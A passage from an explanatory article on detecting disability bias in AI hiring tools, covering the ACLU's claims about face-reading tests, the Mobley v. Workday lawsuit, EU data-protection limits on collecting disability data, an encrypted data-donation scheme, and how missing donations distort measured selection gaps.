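The content of a hiring test can suggest that it disadvantages autistic applicants, even when no one knows which applicants are autistic. If clinicians use similar tasks to look for autism, autistic applicants will probably tend to score lower.

The ACLU made the same kind of argument in 2024 about ADEPT-15, a personality test from the professional services company Aon. HR Dive quotes a statement that applicants rate: "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face." The Autism-Spectrum Quotient, a questionnaire that helps clinicians decide whom to refer for an autism assessment, has a nearly identical item with the wording reversed, about whether people find it easy to work out what somebody is thinking or feeling from their face.

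Clinical research can give some idea of how many autistic people would fail, which a close match in wording cannot show. In 2001 Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published results from the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose one of four words for each expression. Fifteen autistic adults scored 21.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6, and 122 adults from the general population scored 26.2, with a standard deviation of 3.6. If scores follow a bell curve, rejecting everyone who scored below 22 would exclude about 48% of the autistic adults and 10% of the others. Emotify may be easier or harder than this test, and fifteen people is a small group, so the percentages only illustrate how published research could stand in for missing applicant data.

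The job may not need the skill being tested. Reading faces might matter for a crisis counsellor but hardly at all for a payroll clerk. Even for the counsellor, the employer would have to show that matching labels to pictures of faces helps predict how well a person understands clients. Someone who is bad at reading photographs may understand clients well by listening carefully and asking questions.

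The ACLU also argues that Emotify probably counts as a disability inquiry or a medical examination. If so, employers could not use it before making an offer, even if the job needs the skill. In a partial precedent, a US appeals court ruled against Rent-A-Center in 2005 for giving employees who wanted promotion the MMPI, a questionnaire that psychologists use to help diagnose mental illness. But the MMPI is a clinical test, while the ACLU says only that Emotify resembles one, and it is not clear how close the resemblance has to be.

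Criteria could reply that a low score reveals very little about whether someone is autistic. On the illustrative figures, if 2% of applicants are autistic, only about 9% of the people below the cut-off would be:

(0.02 × 48%) / (0.02 × 48% + 0.98 × 10%) ≈ 9%.

This seems a fair answer to the claim that the test exposes people's disabilities, although courts also consider what a test is designed to reveal. It does not answer the screen-out claim, because autistic people below the cut-off would still be rejected, however many others were rejected with them. Criteria's best defence against that claim would be evidence that Emotify scores predict performance in the jobs employers use it for.

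An outside evaluator could test part of this without asking any applicant about disability, by recruiting autistic and non-autistic people who already do the job well and having them take the test. If the failure rates were 48% for autistic people and 10% for non-autistic people, the evaluator would need about 20 people per group, according to the sample-size formula for recruited panels. A high failure rate among autistic people who are good at the job would suggest that the test screens them out and that the job does not require what the test measures.

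### The disability claims against Workday

A screen-out claim is much harder to build against a résumé screener than against Emotify, because applicants can see Emotify's questions but see only a rejection from the screener. The best-known attempt at such a claim is a lawsuit against Workday, whose recruitment software employers use to handle applications.

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday for recruiting, and been rejected every time. Many of the rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that software had made them (HR Dive). The EEOC supported him early in the case, citing guidance on AI and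 adverse impact that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

Jill Hughes, who joined the case later, has asthma and is a cancer survivor. In March 2026 Lin dismissed her disability claim, and the court gave the plaintiffs until 27 March to correct the complaint, HR Dive reported. In the new version, the plaintiffs allege that hiring algorithms can rely on "proxy indicators" of illness, such as medical leave or a pattern that suggests treatment and recovery. On 22 June Lin refused to dismiss the new version. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, gives employment gaps as an example of one such indicator.

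That ruling was on a motion to dismiss, where a court decides whether the plaintiff would have a legal claim if everything in the complaint were true, as the lawyer Heather Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The dispute over Hughes's claim was narrower. Workday objected that the court had not given permission for a new theory about proxies, and Lin found that it had, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She did not find that Workday's software responds to medical leave or employment gaps.

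Workday says the claims are false and that its customers control their own hiring. It also says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". This does not fully answer Hughes, because a work history is a job qualification and can also show signs of an illness.

Workday also says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, but the plaintiffs cannot see the results. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also ruled that Workday need not hand over its customers' applicant data, which it has no legal right to obtain on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she did order Workday to produce the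 records on its own workforce that it prepares for federal agencies. Some of those records relate to its duties as a federal contractor, so they might include answers to the voluntary disability question.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin not to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of nationwide classes, one of them for disability. Workday argues that the classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Data that lack applicants' ages seem unlikely to include their disabilities. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

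Workday's one statistical argument is that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and the nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most job applications fail anyway. If the software raised the rejection rate for people with an employment gap from 95% to 98%, one person's list of rejections would look much the same.

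The on-off switch could allow a better test, though, because an evaluator could compare interview rates before and after an employer turns on a feature. Suppose recruiters interview 5% of applicants with a long gap and 6% of the others before the change, then 2% and 6% after it. If nothing else changed, this would suggest that the software caused the drop for people with gaps, rather than the recruiters' existing preferences. The evaluator wouldn't need to know who is disabled, and paired résumés could then show whether the gap itself was the cause. But the employers hold the data, and some have responded to the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

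### What EU law allows

An employer could avoid these workarounds by collecting disability data in a form it cannot read. The most detailed plan for this comes from Europe, where the law limits both what an organisation may ask and what it may do with such data.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information about health, including disability, as sensitive data and forbids organisations to process it unless an exception applies. The AI Act created an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, which include hiring software. But He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, point out that this exception covers only the data for training, validating and testing a system, not for monitoring its decisions about real applicants.

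Before the EU amended the AI Act this year, the European Commission had proposed extending the exception to organisations that use AI systems, as well as those that develop them, and to systems that are not high-risk. He and colleagues, writing during the negotiations, concluded that even the wider exception would not cover monitoring after release. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For hiring software, these now start in December 2027, so the monitoring that He and colleagues describe as mandatory is not yet compulsory.

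On a cautious reading, a company may use health data, under strict safeguards, to check a system's datasets for bias, but it needs another legal basis to monitor the system's live decisions. A company that wants to use health data more broadly should check the final wording of the amendment.

He and colleagues think the only realistic basis for monitoring is each applicant's explicit consent. An employer can't easily get valid consent, because applicants may fear they won't get the job if they refuse. They propose that an independent organisation, such as a research centre or a charity, ask for the data instead.

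### Donating data under encryption

The plan would apply multi-party computation to hiring. These methods let several organisations calculate a result together without showing each other their data. The Boston Women's Workforce Council already uses them to measure pay gaps across employers that keep their payrolls secret.

1. The job site sends the applicant to a web page run by the independent organisation, along with a code that stands in for their name.
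2. The applicant decides whether to state a disability. The organisation turns the answer into a number, for example 1 for disabled and 0 for not disabled. It gives everyone who declines a dummy value, so the employer cannot tell who answered.
3. The organisation splits each number into two shares using a random number. It sends one share to the employer, keeps the other, and deletes the original answer.
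4. The employer and the organisation run a joint calculation on the shares and the hiring decisions, which produces only group results, such as the selection rate for disabled applicants.

Suppose numbers run from 0 to 99 and then start again at 0. To hide a 1, the organisation splits it into two shares using a random number, say 62. It gives the employer 1 + 62 = 63 and keeps 100 − 62 = 38. The shares add up to 101, which wraps round to 1. The employer learns nothing from the 63 alone, because hiding a 0 with the random number 63 would have given the same share.

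If everyone in the pool answered, each side would add up its own shares, and the sum of the two totals would be the number of disabled people. To leave out dummy values and compare hiring decisions, the two sides need a longer exchange of scrambled messages, but neither has to reveal an individual answer.

He and colleagues checked the software on invented applicants, and its results matched an ordinary calculation to about one part in a billion. They then ran it on 1.78 million applications from 687,638 people for 8,429 jobs on a large European job site, which took about 46 minutes. However, this run used only age and gender, which applicants had already given the site, and the researchers themselves acted as the independent organisation. The trial shows that the computing is practical, but it provides no evidence about how many applicants would state a disability.

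The privacy protection also has two gaps. The independent organisation sees the original answer before splitting it, so applicants have to trust it to delete the data. Splitting the answer in the applicant's browser would remove that risk. The employer and the organisation could also recover every answer by combining their shares, and the protocol relies on them not doing so.

The published results can reveal individual answers, too. The trial's dashboard supports daily monitoring of single job offers. Suppose it shows 2 disabled people among 40 applicants on Monday and 3 among 41 on Tuesday. The employer knows who applied on Tuesday and can conclude that this person is disabled. An evaluator could prevent this by publishing results less often, hiding small counts or adding random noise. He and colleagues prefer to avoid noise because hiring samples are already small.

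The samples of disabled donors would be very small. The jobs in the trial had an average of 211 applications each. If 10% came from disabled people and a fifth of those people donated their data, the evaluator would have about four disabled donors per job, and would need to pool figures over many jobs to learn much.

### When rejected people do not donate

Encryption may reassure people, but many will still decline, and the results then depend on why. Statisticians distinguish three situations.

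- Data are *missing completely at random* if whether somebody answers is unrelated to anything that matters for the test.
- They are *missing at random* if answering depends only on things the evaluator can see, such as the applicant's education or whether the employer rejected them.
- They are *missing not at random* if answering still depends on the missing information itself, here disability, after allowing for everything the evaluator can see.

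Suppose 1,000 disabled people and 9,000 others apply for jobs. The system selects 100 of the disabled applicants (10%) and 1,800 of the others (20%), so the true gap is 10 percentage points. The table shows what an evaluator would measure under three patterns of donation.

| Who donates | Disabled donors selected | Other donors selected | Measured gap | Gap after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
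| 40% of everybody | 40 of 400 (10%) | 720 of 3,600 (20%) | 10 points | 10 points |
| 40% of selected people, 20% of rejected people | 40 of 220 (18%) | 720 of 2,160 (33%) | 15 points | 10 points |
| 20% of rejected disabled people, 40% of everybody else | 40 of 220 (18%) | 720 of 3,600 (20%) | 2 points | 2 points |

When all rejected people donate half as often as selected people, the data are missing at random and the evaluator can correct for this by weighting the donors. Each selected donor counts as 2.5 applicants and each rejected donor as 5. The weighting turns the 40 selected and 180 rejected disabled donors back into 100 and 900 applicants, and restores the true selection rates for both groups.

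When only rejected *disabled* people donate less often, the data are missing not at random and weighting by result hardly helps. Rejected people as a whole donate at a rate of 38%, close to the 40% among selected people, so the evaluator sees nothing to correct. The system selects disabled people half as often as others, but the measured gap is 2 points, small enough to dismiss. More donations would not necessarily help. If 45% of rejected disabled people and 90% of everyone else donated, instead of 20% and 40%, the overall rate would be 86%, well above the DWP's 70% threshold, and the measured gap would still be 2 points.

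He and colleagues think this kind of missing data is very plausible in practice. They suggest that evaluators could then report a range, as with proxies. In the example, assigning every non-donor to whichever group gives the most extreme result produces a range from 38 points against disabled people to 78 points in their favour. They acknowledge that such ranges may be too wide to act on.

An anonymous survey of applicants could help more. If it showed that 10% of applicants are disabled, but only 220 of the 3,820 donors (under 6%) were, the evaluator would suspect that disabled people were holding back. The evaluator could then assume that selected disabled people donate as often as other selected people, which is more plausible than the same assumption about rejected people. The 40 selected disabled donors would then represent 100 selected people among 1,000 disabled applicants, which gives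 the true selection rate of 10%. If selected disabled people were more reluctant to donate than other selected people, that estimate would be too low.

The timing of the request also matters, and He and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their legal analysis, applicants consent only after they learn the result, when refusing can no longer harm their chances. In their protocol, the site sends applicants to the donation page as soon as they have applied. Asking this early means that a rejection cannot put anybody off donating, but applicants may worry that their answer will reach the employer. Waiting until after the result makes consent freer but creates the risk in the example. A job site could ask a random half of applicants at each point and compare how many rejected applicants in each half stated a disability.
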